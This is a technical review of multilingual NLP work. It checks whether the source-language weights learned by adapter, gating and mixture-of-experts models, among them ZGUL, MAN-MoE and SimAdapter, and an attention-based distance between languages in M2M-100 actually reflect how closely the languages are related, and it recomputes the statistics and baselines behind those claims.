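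The baseline is still the most useful part of the design. It has the same adapters, targets and relatedness scores as ZGUL, so its low correlations show that the choice of languages doesn't automatically produce a high correlation, and that something in ZGUL's training did. But the comparison doesn't show whether ZGUL learned fine distinctions between related languages or only to give English less weight than the other sources.

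### LANG2VEC and the relatedness scores share their data

LANG2VEC's query and keys come from URIEL's syntactic features, and syntactic similarity, which is half of the relatedness score, comes from the same kind of features. The two computations are also similar. Cosine similarity starts with the dot product of two feature vectors, and LANG2VEC takes the dot product of two feature vectors after transforming them with trained matrices. Without the transformations, its scores would be counts of shared features.

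Training can change the transformations considerably, so a high correlation is not guaranteed. But it would be surprising if weights computed from syntactic features were unrelated to syntactic similarity. Rathore and colleagues attribute LANG2VEC's advantage over FUSION to the shared features. Those features also make LANG2VEC's higher correlations weaker evidence, because URIEL is partly being compared with itself.

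The genetic half of the score may also overlap with LANG2VEC's input. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the database, reported that recorded values cover only 34% of the syntactic features of its languages. Littell and colleagues fill each gap with a weighted vote among the ten nearest languages, using an average of genetic, geographic and feature distance. When they hid known values and predicted them this way, about 93% of the predictions were right.

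Their example is Slovak, for which the databases they used had no relevant syntactic features. They reason that Slovak is probably very similar to Czech and somewhat similar to the other West Slavic languages, and the procedure fills in its vector accordingly. The result may well be accurate, but it describes Slovak's relatives and neighbours, so a network that takes this vector as input gets information about ancestry and geography labelled as syntax.

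It is not certain whether ZGUL reads filled-in values. Rathore and colleagues write that they follow the implementation of *UDapter* (Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues, 2020), a multilingual parser that generates its adapters from a description of each language. Üstün and colleagues used the values that Littell and colleagues had predicted. The *lang2vec* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists two options that would fit. "syntax_average" returns "--" where a value is missing, while "syntax_knn" has a prediction in every gap. Rathore and colleagues do not name the option they chose in the instructions published with their code. A neural network cannot take a dash as a number, so the version with predictions would have been the convenient choice, and the reference to UDapter also suggests that they used it.

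FUSION gives a cleaner test because it receives no language features. Its correlations are lower than LANG2VEC's in all four groups, and in the African group its 0.20 is barely above the baseline's 0.18. FUSION still isn't completely independent of the features, because the two networks train together and, from the second layer onwards, the vectors that reach FUSION have already passed through mixtures that LANG2VEC helped to set. Even so, FUSION's correlations of 0.85 for Slavic and 0.67 for Indo-Aryan are harder to explain by shared data than any of LANG2VEC's.

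### Very few pairs

The correlations are based on 8 to 24 pairs per group. Rathore and colleagues write that they computed the correlation for each test language, but they report one value per group. They may have pooled all the pairs in a group, or computed one correlation per test language and averaged the results.

If they pooled the pairs, a standard approximation gives the uncertainty. One converts r to

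z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs, and converts the two limits back. For LANG2VEC in the Germanic group, r = 0.57 becomes z = 0.648. With nine pairs the margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.800, so z lies between −0.153 and 1.448, and r between −0.15 and 0.90. The same calculation for every group gives these 95% intervals:

| Group | Pairs | LANG2VEC | FUSION |
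|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 9 | −0.15 to 0.90 | −0.31 to 0.86 |
| Slavic | 12 | 0.76 to 0.98 | 0.54 to 0.96 |
| African | 24 | 0.27 to 0.81 | −0.22 to 0.56 |
| Indo-Aryan | 8 | 0.25 to 0.96 | −0.07 to 0.93 |

Both Germanic intervals include zero, as do the FUSION intervals for the African and Indo-Aryan groups. Of the FUSION correlations, only the Slavic one is clearly different from zero.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent when they aren't. The weights for each target add up to one, so if Russian gets more, English or Czech must get less. All the targets in a group also share the same three or four sources, so if a tagger generally gives one source more weight, that affects the pairs for every target.

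Averaging over targets would not help. A Germanic or Slavic target has only three sources, so a correlation over them can easily be large by chance. If weights and relatedness were independent and normally distributed, r would be above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

Rathore and colleagues call the correlation significant in their conclusion, but they report no significance test. They repeated part of the accuracy comparison for the Germanic and Indo-Aryan groups with XLM-R instead of mBERT. They do not report correlations for the XLM-R models, which would have been a helpful check on the mBERT correlations.

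### Identical rows in the similarity table

There is a problem with the relatedness scores behind the Slavic results, which look like the strongest evidence. The appendix of the ZGUL paper has a table of syntactic similarity between the 15 targets and 11 other languages. The rows for Upper Sorbian, Old East Slavic, Old Church Slavonic and Nigerian Pidgin are identical. Each of the four has a similarity of 0.43 to English and Russian, 0.34 to Czech, 0.42 to Hindi and 0.31 to Urdu, for example.

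Upper Sorbian is a living language of eastern Germany, the next two are medieval Slavic languages, and Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based creole of West Africa. It is hard to believe that they are all at the same grammatical distance from each of 11 languages. Empty feature vectors would explain the match, since Toossi and colleagues found that URIEL appears to treat all undocumented languages as identical. Rathore and colleagues do not comment on the matching rows, so this explanation is an inference, but no other obvious one fits.

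If this is right, the syntactic scores of these four targets only reflect how many features the databases record as present in each source. If similarity is one minus the distance and there are 103 features, a score of 0.43 corresponds to about 40 features present and 0.34 to about 27. Czech would then score lower than Russian because the databases mark fewer features as present for Czech, and the grammar of Upper Sorbian would play no part. Nine of the 12 syntactic scores in the Slavic group, and the four for Nigerian Pidgin in the African group, would reflect only these feature counts.

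Linguists class Upper Sorbian, for example, as West Slavic like Czech, and Russian as East Slavic. Yet Upper Sorbian's overall relatedness score is higher for Russian (0.515) than for Czech (0.455). Most of the difference comes from the doubtful syntactic scores, and the genetic scores add a little (0.60 for Russian, 0.57 for Czech). The correlation here would therefore be lower if the weights favoured Czech, in line with the accepted family tree, than if they favoured Russian.

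Missing data would also affect LANG2VEC. If ZGUL uses filled-in features, all of Upper Sorbian's are guesses based on related and neighbouring languages. If it puts the same number in every gap, Upper Sorbian, Old East Slavic and Old Church Slavonic have identical inputs, and LANG2VEC must give all three identical weights until entropy minimisation changes them. Either way, LANG2VEC does not learn from recorded facts about the syntax of these languages.

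### Weights that ignore the target

Identical weights for every Slavic target would not have spoiled the correlation. Take a tagger that gives English 0.2, Russian 0.4 and Czech 0.4, whatever language it is tagging. It makes no distinction among the Slavic languages, either as sources or as targets. The appendix gives these relatedness scores, each the mean of a genetic and a syntactic similarity:

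| Target | English | Russian | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomak | (0.14 + 0.52)/2 = 0.330 | (0.43 + 0.54)/2 = 0.485 | (0.43 + 0.45)/2 = 0.440 |
| Upper Sorbian | (0.10 + 0.43)/2 = 0.265 | (0.60 + 0.43)/2 = 0.515 | (0.57 + 0.34)/2 = 0.455 |
| Old East Slavic | (0.10 + 0.43)/2 = 0.265 | (0.60 + 0.43)/2 = 0.515 | (0.43 + 0.34)/2 = 0.385 |
| Old Church Slavonic | (0.10 + 0.43)/2 = 0.265 | (0.60 + 0.43)/2 = 0.515 | (0.43 + 0.34)/2 = 0.385 |

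The 12 scores add up to 4.820, for an average of 0.4017. The average weight is 1/3, so the English weights are 0.1333 below average, and the Russian and Czech weights are 0.0667 above it.

The correlation needs three sums. (Dividing each of them by 12 would turn them into averages, but the twelves cancel.) The first is the sum of the products of the deviations. The four English scores add up to 1.125, which is 0.4817 less than four times the average. The eight others add up to 3.695, which is 0.4817 more than eight times the average. So the sum of products is

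(−0.1333)(−0.4817) + (0.0667)(0.4817) = 0.0642 + 0.0321 = 0.0963

The second is the sum of the squared deviations of the weights:

4 × 0.1333² + 8 × 0.0667² = 0.1067

The third, the sum of the squared deviations of the scores, is 0.1115. Then

r = 0.0963 / √(0.1067 × 0.1115) = 0.0963 / 0.1091 = 0.88

This is higher than the 0.85 for FUSION and not far below the 0.93 for LANG2VEC. Computing r separately for each of the four targets and averaging the results gives 0.91, so pooling makes little difference.

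The size of the preference doesn't matter either, because r doesn't depend on scale. Weights of 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34 also give 0.88. If the tagger gives Russian more weight than Czech for every target, with weights of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35, r rises to 0.96, above both reported values.

This is because 93% of the variation in the Slavic group's scores comes from differences between the sources' averages, and only the remaining 7% depends on the particular target. English scores low and Russian scores high for every target, so a fixed preference for some sources over others is enough to match nearly all of the pattern. The highest correlation that fixed weights can reach is the square root of that share, √0.93 = 0.96.

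The same calculation works for the other groups, though for Indo-Aryan it uses the published relatedness scores because the table of genetic similarity has no column for Urdu. In the table below, "English low" means that English gets less weight than the other sources, which share the rest equally, and that the weights are the same for every target. "Best fixed" is the highest correlation that any set of weights can produce if it is the same for every target. Both assume that the pairs are pooled.

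| Group | LANG2VEC | FUSION | English low | Best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Slavic | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| African | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Indo-Aryan | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

In three of the four groups, giving English less weight than the other sources yields a correlation about as high as the reported ones. FUSION never exceeds the best fixed weights. Many factors other than fine degrees of relatedness could lead a tagger to give English less weight. In the Indo-Aryan group, for example, English is the only source in the Latin script.

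Fixed weights are a hypothetical case, and there is some evidence against it for LANG2VEC. Rathore and colleagues published a heat map of its weights for each target beside one of the relatedness scores. They point out that the highest weight is on Bengali for Assamese and on Hindi for Bhojpuri. These two sources also have the highest relatedness scores for those targets. LANG2VEC's weights therefore differ between the two targets, which the correlation of 0.81 could not show. They published no such map for FUSION.

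LANG2VEC evidently did not choose Hindi for Bhojpuri on syntactic similarity alone, which would have favoured Urdu (0.69, against 0.56 for Hindi). Hindi leads in the combined score, which is half syntactic and half genetic, by 0.47 to 0.43, and only because its genetic similarity is higher. The published figures imply a genetic similarity to Bhojpuri of about 0.17 for Urdu and 0.37 for Hindi. That gap is odd for two languages with nearly the same grammar and basic vocabulary, and it may reflect the number of levels in the family tree more than real ancestry. Features filled in from related languages could have led LANG2VEC to Hindi. Entropy minimisation could have done so too, because it responds to the text itself, and the Bhojpuri test sentences are in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

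LANG2VEC clearly exceeds what fixed weights can reach only in the African group, where its correlation is 0.61 against 0.49. If the pairs were pooled, its weights must vary with the target in a way that follows relatedness, though not necessarily for many targets. English and Nigerian Pidgin have a relatedness score of 0.665, against a group average of 0.254, and this one pair out of 24 accounts for 35% of the variation in the scores. If the weights were equal across sources for the other five targets, and favoured English by any amount over the other three sources for Nigerian Pidgin, the correlation would be 0.58.

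## Source weights in two earlier models: MAN-MoE and SimAdapter

A single pair like English and Nigerian Pidgin can produce most of a correlation, so it helps to look at the weights themselves. Two papers published charts of source weights before ZGUL. *Multi-Source Cross-Lingual Model Transfer* (Chen, Awadallah and colleagues, 2018) charts them for a text model called MAN-MoE, and *Exploiting Adapters for Cross-lingual Low-resource Speech Recognition* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) charts them for a method called SimAdapter. Both teams inspected the charts by eye, without computing a correlation, and saw that related languages often had high weights. But the charts also contain exceptions, and the accuracy figures in both papers raise doubts about how much the weights matter.

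### MAN-MoE: a gate that identifies languages

MAN-MoE starts from word vectors rather than a pretrained model like mBERT. Another program has already aligned these vectors across languages, so words with similar meanings lie close together whatever their language. MAN-MoE extracts shared features and private features from the vectors.

To keep the shared features free of anything specific to one language, Chen and colleagues train two networks against each other. The extractor produces the features, and the discriminator predicts the text's language from them. The extractor learns to make those predictions fail. This step needs only unlabelled text, so it can include the target language. But the features have to suit every language at once. With English, Spanish and Chinese as sources and German as the target, the extractor tends to discard whatever German shares with English but not with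 Chinese.

The private features are there to recover that material. A network reads the sentence and produces a vector h for each word. Each source language has an expert, a small network that transforms h in its own way, and a gate mixes the results:

α = softmax(W h)

private features = α₁E₁(h) + α₂E₂(h) + …

Here W is a trained matrix, E₁ is the expert for the first source language and α₁ is its source weight. The source weights depend only on h, unlike the weights in AdapterFusion.

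During training, each word from a source language adds a penalty of −ln α, where α is the weight the gate gives to the expert for that language. If the gate gives the Spanish expert a weight of 0.7 for a Spanish word, the penalty is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The gate therefore learns to identify the language of each word. It is not trained on the target language, so when the model processes German as the target, the gate divides its weight among the experts for the source languages.

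Chen and colleagues call these the optimal expert weights. But the language penalty trains the gate to identify which source language a word resembles, rather than which one helps with the task. Task errors also influence the gate, to a degree that varies because the researchers multiplied the language penalty by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for three different datasets. Even these errors come only from source languages, each of which has its own expert.

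They charted the weights for named-entity recognition and for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, averaging them over the words of each sentence and then over all sentences in a validation set. Each dataset has four languages, and each target in the table below has the other three as its sources.

| Task | Target | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | German | English, Dutch | Spanish |
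| Named entities | Dutch | German | Spanish |
| Named entities | Spanish | German | English, Dutch |
| Reviews | German | English, French | Japanese |
| Reviews | French | English, German | Japanese |
| Reviews | Japanese | French, English | German |

Chen and colleagues take the charts as support for their hypothesis that the model makes informed decisions about what to share. The German, Dutch and French rows fit that hypothesis. The preference for German when the target is Spanish is harder to explain, and they give no reason for it. English, German and Dutch are all Germanic languages, so they are about equally related to Spanish by descent. In vocabulary, English should be the closest of the three, because it has borrowed heavily from French and Latin.

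Japanese is unrelated to all three of its sources, so ancestry does not explain why French and English get more weight than German. Chen and colleagues leave the cause open, and suggest that the difference may matter little because the model probably relies on the shared features for Japanese. The gate may also be responding to errors in the alignment of the Japanese word vectors. The usual alignment method failed on Japanese, and with a substitute, a plain classifier trained on the three European languages got only 53% of the Japanese reviews right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

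Even where the weights look sensible, they may have made little difference. In named-entity recognition, a plain model trained on all three sources together, with no gate or experts, had an average F1 of 65.3, and MAN-MoE scored 66.2 with the same kind of input. For Spanish the scores were 70.4 and 71.0, so the odd preference for German can't have lowered or raised the score much compared with pooling the data.

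### Removing the experts

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of the model and measured how its results changed. They used a third dataset, of commands to a virtual assistant about navigation, calendars and files. The model has to label the parts of each command, such as a place or a starting time. The targets were German, Spanish and Chinese, each with the other two and English as sources. MAN-MoE has a second set of gated experts in its final stage, which turns the features into labels, and they also tried removing that set.

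| Version (average F1) | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.7 | 62.6 | 35.1 |
| Without the private experts | 48.2 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Without the final-stage experts | 65.3 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Without either set of experts | 52.9 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Without the discriminator | 61.1 | 60.1 | 19.4 |
| Plain model trained on all three sources | 60.0 | 57.8 | 21.0 |

German loses 17.5 points without the private experts, but this drop overstates their value. The score rises to 52.9 when the final-stage experts are also removed, and the plain model, which has no experts, reaches 60.0, 5.7 points below the full model. Training against the discriminator probably removes much of the information that helps with German, and the private experts restore it. For Chinese, removing the discriminator lowers the score far more than removing the private experts. This is consistent with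 what Chen and colleagues suggest about Japanese, although the task is also different.

The ablation shows that the private features matter, but it gives little evidence about their weights because it removes every language's expert at once. Equal weights might have worked about as well, but Chen and colleagues did not try them. They also did not chart the weights for the virtual assistant data, so no dataset has both a chart and an ablation.

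### SimAdapter: sources that compete with the target's own adapter

Hou and colleagues took a speech recogniser trained on about 5,000 hours of recordings in 42 languages. They froze it and trained adapters for five source languages: Russian, Welsh, Italian, Basque and Portuguese. Their targets were Romanian, Czech, Breton, Arabic and Ukrainian, with between 3 and 21 hours of transcribed speech each. Because the targets have labelled data, each can have its own adapter, unlike the targets in ZGUL. The source adapters then share the weight that doesn't go to the target's adapter.

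SimAdapter uses the same kind of attention as AdapterFusion in 12 encoder layers, which process the sound, and 6 decoder layers, which produce the text. The value matrix starts close to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and a penalty keeps it there. This makes the attention weights easier to interpret, because training cannot easily offset a small weight by enlarging the value it multiplies.

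In early trials, the attention often drifted away from the target's own adapter, and results were generally poor. Hou and colleagues therefore added a guide loss, −log α, where α is now the weight on the target's adapter. They average this loss over time steps and examples and sum it over layers. It has the same form as the penalty in MAN-MoE, and it pushes weight onto the target's adapter whether or not that reduces errors.

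The guide loss also tends to even out the source weights. Its derivative with respect to a source's attention score equals that source's weight, so it pushes down hardest on the score of the source with the most weight. Versions of the model without a target adapter or guide loss therefore give the clearest view of the sources.

For Ukrainian, that version tends to give the most weight to Russian. Hou and colleagues suggest this could be because the two languages are similar. When they include a Ukrainian adapter, attention shifts mainly to it, and the guide loss strengthens the shift.

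In the first encoder layer, the weights are nearly uniform across the sources for both Ukrainian and Czech. Hou and colleagues found that the adapters there hardly change the signal, which is enough to explain the uniform weights. If every adapter returns almost the same vector, the keys are almost the same too, and softmax gives each of the five sources a weight of about 0.2. Any other weights would produce nearly the same output. Rathore and colleagues averaged over layers for ZGUL, and that average would count such a layer as much as one where the choice of adapter matters.

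When the researchers stopped mixing adapters in the top five decoder layers, the average word error rate rose from 47.5 to 48.0, even though the target's adapter often has a weight of about 100% in the upper decoder layers. (This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words of the correct transcript, so lower is better.) Either small weights on the sources still matter, or the value matrices improve the output without the sources.

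### Did the source adapters reduce errors?

Hou and colleagues report word error rates for several combinations of adapters. "No adapters" means they trained only an output layer for the target language on top of the frozen model.

| Target | Hours of training speech | No adapters | Five sources | Own adapter | Own and five sources | Own and five sources, with guide loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
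| Czech | 20.7 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 37.9 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Ukrainian | 17.4 | 82.7 | 69.1 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Arabic | 7.9 | 81.7 | 64.7 | 47.3 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Romanian | 3.0 | 64.0 | 67.8 | 48.3 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Breton | 2.8 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 58.2 |

The benefit of the five source adapters does not track how closely the target is related to the source languages. The adapters lowered the error rate by 17 points for Arabic, which is unrelated to any source language, but raised it by 4 points for Romanian, which is closely related to two of them, Italian and Portuguese. The gains are larger for targets with more training speech. SimAdapter learns its attention matrices from that speech, and these matrices add about 3.5 million trainable parameters to a model that otherwise trains 0.7 million. Some of the apparent transfer from the sources may therefore be further training on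 the target.

Without the guide loss, adding the five sources to the target's own adapter worsened results for four of the five targets. The attention may have put too much weight on sources that did not help, or the new matrices may have overfitted to a few hours of speech.

In a more direct test, Hou and colleagues combined the Ukrainian adapter with one source adapter at a time. The error rate was 47.73 with Russian and 48.70 with Italian, compared with 50.84 for the Ukrainian adapter alone. Russian helped more, as they expected, but Italian, a much more distant relative of Ukrainian, still lowered the error rate by 2.14 points, more than two thirds of the 3.11-point reduction with Russian. The two source adapters were trained on similar amounts of speech, 81 hours for Russian and 89 for Italian.

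However, these figures come from different set-ups. The model that scored 50.84 has no attention matrices, and it trained for at most 100 passes through the data, against 200 for SimAdapter, with a different batch size and learning rate. Some or even all of the 2.14 points might have come from the extra parameters and training rather than from Italian. The comparison between Russian and Italian is fairer, but it rests on one reported result for each, and the 0.97-point difference could shrink or disappear if the models were retrained.

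The model with all five sources scored 48.73, about the same as with Italian alone and a point worse than with Russian alone. It could have come close to the Russian result by giving the other four sources almost no weight, so its attention weights were evidently not the best possible.

In *FAD-X*, Lee, Hwang and Kim (2022) ran the control missing from the Ukrainian test. They worked with text and used attention to mix task adapters trained in different languages. They compared the mixture with a model that used only the target language's adapters, and with a version of that model enlarged by as many parameters as the attention uses.

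| Task | Target's adapters only | Enlarged version | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, eight languages (F1) | 70.36 | 70.66 | 75.65 |
| Review ratings, six languages (accuracy) | 35.06 | 43.56 | 47.13 |

The extra parameters account for about 6% of the improvement in named-entity recognition and 70% of the improvement in review ratings. Their share in the Ukrainian test is unknown and may fall outside this range.

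### A close relative with too much weight

*Sequential Adapter Stacking for Cross-Lingual Low-Resource ASR* describes a similar test on Whisper, a large multilingual speech recogniser. The experimenters used a lighter form of SimAdapter's attention, without the guide loss, to combine each target's own adapter with one source. These are the word error rates:

| Target | Own adapter | With closest source | With second-closest source | With Mandarin |
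|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asturian | 16.8 | 20.4 (Spanish) | 16.9 (French) | 16.9 |
| Assamese | 40.5 | 39.7 (Bengali) | 42.6 (Hindi) | 40.2 |
| Xhosa | 49.6 | 45.1 (Zulu) | 55.0 (Swahili) | 51.0 |

Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain, did worst with its closest relative, Spanish. In the deep layers of the encoder, the weight on the Asturian adapter fell to about 40%, with the other 60% on Spanish. The experimenters attribute the extra errors to this reliance on Spanish, so in this case a high weight on a close relative went with lower accuracy.

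The Spanish adapter did contain useful knowledge. When the experimenters placed a new Asturian adapter on top of the Spanish one instead of mixing the two by attention, the error rate fell to 14.9, compared with 15.9 for French and 16.3 for Mandarin. Relatedness correctly predicted the best source, but a large attention weight on that source did not mean that the model used it well.

For Xhosa, mixing in Zulu reduced the error rate from 49.6 to 45.1, but doubling the Xhosa adapter's internal size, with no second language, reduced it almost as much, to 45.6. Stacking a Xhosa adapter on the Zulu one reduced it to 38.5, so here too the attention model gained much less from the close relative than was possible.

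### Weights that follow the task

In *Incremental Multilingual Text2Cypher with Adapter Combination*, Ozsoy (2026) gives examples of learned weights in a language model that turns questions into Cypher, a database query language. The model has adapters for English, Spanish and Turkish, and a small network computes a weight for each adapter for each question. This network learns only from errors in the output, whereas the gate in MAN-MoE is penalized for misidentifying the language.

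The network still gives the most weight to the adapter for the question's own language (0.83 for an English question, 0.96 for a Spanish one and 0.78 for a Turkish one). Because every input language has an adapter, identifying the language and choosing the most useful adapter usually lead to the same weights. The examples therefore don't show how the network would treat a language without an adapter.

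Ozsoy also tried equal weights, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tried. Overlap with the correct query, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.79 with learned weights and 0.75 with equal weights. Learned weights scored 0.07 higher for Turkish but only 0.01 higher for English, even though the weights in the English example are far from equal.

Some models learn weights over adapters that are not tied to particular languages. The speech recogniser in *MOSA* (2025) has four shared adapters. One of them has a high weight for every language, and the weights on the other three vary by language.

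*Low-Resource Machine Translation through the Lens of Personalized Federated Learning* (Moskvoretskii, Tupitsa et al., 2024) ties the weights more directly to usefulness. It weights training data instead of adapters. At each training step, the method looks for the mixture of languages that most reduces the error on held-out text in the target language. Among the other languages, it relied mainly on Indonesian for Javanese, and on Indonesian and Malay for Tagalog. All four languages are from the same family. Tamil, which is from an unrelated family, had the least weight, but its weight never fell to zero.

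Adding Croatian, Serbian, Macedonian, Estonian and Hungarian to the training data raised the translation score for Javanese slightly, from 19.74 to 19.98. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think unrelated languages help by keeping the model from overfitting the small Javanese dataset. If so, some of a source language's weight can be justified even if it doesn't resemble the target.

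## Language families in the attention and routing of pretrained models

MAN-MoE and SimAdapter have a labelled module for every source language, so researchers can see how much weight Russian or German gets. Most large multilingual models have no such modules, but researchers can still record a model's attention or routing weights for each of two languages, measure how much the two patterns differ, and check whether the differences are smaller between related languages.

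### From attention to a distance between languages

*Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses M2M-100, a model that translates between 100 languages. Its encoder reads the original sentence, and its decoder writes the translation one word piece at a time. For each piece, the decoder computes cross-attention, or word-level attention over the original sentence.

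Zhao and colleagues ran M2M-100 on 3,003 English news sentences, translating them into 99 languages, and computed what they call the Attention Transport Distance (ATD) between every two of those languages. For each translation, they first average the attention over the pieces that the decoder wrote:

a(t) = (1/T) · (A(1, t) + A(2, t) + … + A(T, t))

Here A(s, t) is the attention weight from piece s of the translation to piece t of the English sentence, and T is the number of pieces in the translation. The result, a(t), is the share of the total attention that English piece t received. French and Turkish translations may differ in length, but each now has one number per piece of the same English sentence. Zhao and colleagues also average over attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention operation in each layer.

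They compare the two sets of shares with the Wasserstein-2 distance. If each set is pictured as a row of piles of earth, the distance is the square root of the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where moving an amount m over k positions takes m × k² work. Suppose a three-word sentence has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one language and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in another. Moving 0.2 straight from the first word to the third would take 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Moving 0.2 from the first word to the second and another 0.2 from the second to the third takes only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the distance is √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Averaging such distances over all layers and sentences gives the ATD.

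The appendix instead describes the calculation as the squared difference between the running totals of the shares. In the example, that gives √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, not 0.63. This may only be loose wording, but if the code works this way, the published figures are not Wasserstein-2 distances.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade M2M-100's translations into each language as 1, 0.5 or 0, and kept the 81 languages whose 2,000 best translations averaged at least 0.2. A language could qualify with 40% of those translations partly right and the rest incoherent.

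### Families, neighbours and anomalies

These are some of the distances:

| Languages | ATD | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Czech and Slovak | 0.91 | Close relatives |
| Serbian and Croatian | 1.02 | Nearly the same language, different scripts |
| Serbian and Russian | 1.19 | Relatives, same script |
| Hindi and Urdu | 1.27 | Nearly the same language, different scripts |
| Hebrew and Vietnamese | 1.33 | Unrelated |
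| Indonesian and Tagalog | 1.44 | Same family |
| Urdu and Persian | 1.49 | More distant relatives, same script |
| Russian and Belarusian | 1.90 | Close relatives |
| Arabic and Amharic | 2.29 | Same family |
| Tamil and its nearest neighbour | 2.53 | |

Zhao and colleagues turned the distances into a tree by neighbour-joining, a method biologists use to reconstruct the descent of species. It repeatedly joins two languages that are close to each other compared with their distances from all the rest. They cut the tree into seven clusters. The Niger-Congo languages, such as Zulu and Yoruba, are all together. So are most Indo-European languages, with compact Romance and Slavic groups among them. The Austronesian languages form two groups, one around Indonesian and one of languages from the Philippines. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3, a general language model not built for translation,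 the families were still visible but less distinct.

They report a correlation of 0.988 between the model's distances and the path lengths on the tree they built from those distances. This measures how closely the tree preserves the distances, so a tree that contradicted the accepted language families could score just as high. To compare the clusters with linguists' work, they coloured an established Indo-European tree by cluster and inspected it by eye, without computing a score.

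Some clusters follow geography instead of ancestry. Finnish and Estonian are closer to Lithuanian and Latvian, their unrelated neighbours, than to Hungarian, which is in their own family. Tamil and Malayalam, two Dravidian languages of southern India, cluster with Hindi and other Indo-Aryan languages. Chinese, Japanese and Korean cluster together, as do Georgian and Armenian. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to borrowed vocabulary but did not test that explanation. It is plausible, since neighbouring languages often share many words.

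The anomalies suggest that ATD also depends on how well M2M-100 handles a language. Tamil and Amharic are far from almost every other language, and their translations are among the worst of the 81 languages. Belarusian is more than twice as far from Russian as Czech is from Slovak, and it is also far from the other Slavic languages. Zhao and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they note that M2M-100 does not translate especially well into Belarusian. Poor translation may make the attention erratic, which would place a language far from its relatives whatever its grammar. ATD, like URIEL's distances, is then least reliable for the languages with the fewest resources. Zhao and colleagues also have no firm explanation for why Hebrew is closer to Vietnamese than Indonesian is to Tagalog.

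### Word order

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether languages with the same basic order of subject, verb and object are closer together. For each of three languages, they left out its relatives and the languages that had strongly influenced it, then averaged its distances to the rest. The number of languages in each average is in brackets.

| Language | Same word order | Different word order | p |
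|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (verb last) | 1.87 (16) | 1.77 (62) | 0.946 |
| Xhosa (verb in the middle) | 1.80 (48) | 1.98 (25) | < 0.001 |
| Vietnamese (verb in the middle) | 1.41 (50) | 1.73 (25) | < 0.001 |

Japanese shows no effect, while Xhosa and Vietnamese show clear ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that linguists would expect the opposite, because languages that put the verb last tend to resemble each other more than those that put it in the middle.

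The groups differ in more than word order. Most of the languages with the same word order as Vietnamese are European, but hardly any of the 25 others are. Zhao and colleagues found elsewhere that Vietnamese is unexpectedly close to the major European languages, so this anomaly could produce the whole effect. The 25 also include Tamil and Amharic, which raise the average for the 16 languages with Japanese word order too. The p-values are also too small, because the test treats related languages such as Czech, Slovak and Polish as independent observations.

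ATD is also poorly suited to detecting word order. If two translations contained equivalent words in different orders, and equivalent words attended to the English sentence in the same way, the first averaging step would give both translations identical shares and the distance between them would be zero. Word order can therefore affect ATD only indirectly.

### Using the distance in training

Zhao and colleagues tested whether changing the attention patterns improves translation, which it should not do if the patterns only reflect relatedness. They trained M2M-100 further on up to 50,000 sentence pairs each for Pashto, Marathi and Icelandic. In one version, they added a penalty that grows with the distance between the language's attention and that of a better-resourced relative (Persian, Hindi and Norwegian respectively). This version translated better throughout training on all four measures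 they used, though they present the gains only as curves.

They then replaced the relative with Spanish or Arabic, and the penalty still generally improved the translations by similar amounts, though they report that the related language gave the most consistent results. They suggest that translation needs some of the same attention patterns in every language. The experiment is therefore evidence that attention patterns from a well-trained language are useful, but only weak evidence that the language has to be a relative. A penalty that smoothed the attention without using another language would have been a good further control.

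### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, which have another set of weights to compare. Some of their layers contain many alternative networks, called experts. For each word piece, a small network called the router scores all the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the word piece. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores. OLMoE, for example, uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each word piece.

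These weights resemble the source weights in MAN-MoE, but nobody assigns the experts to languages, so any link between an expert and a language has to develop during training. Training usually includes a penalty that pushes the router to spread word pieces evenly over all the experts.

Such links emerge in translation models. In *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Elbayad, Sun and Bhosale (2022) counted how many experts handle half of the word pieces for each translation direction, and found that the decoder uses fewer experts for low-resource target languages. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022) studied a model with 1,536 experts that covers 202 languages. They scored each expert's importance for a language by how often the router ranked it first and how much weight it had in those cases.

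Grouping languages by the importance of the decoder's experts put some related languages together, such as Russian with Belarusian, and Portuguese with Asturian and French. Another group consisted of Yue Chinese, Korean and Japanese, which are not related. Belarusian's place beside Russian suggests that its isolation in the ATD results is due to M2M-100 or the method, not the language.

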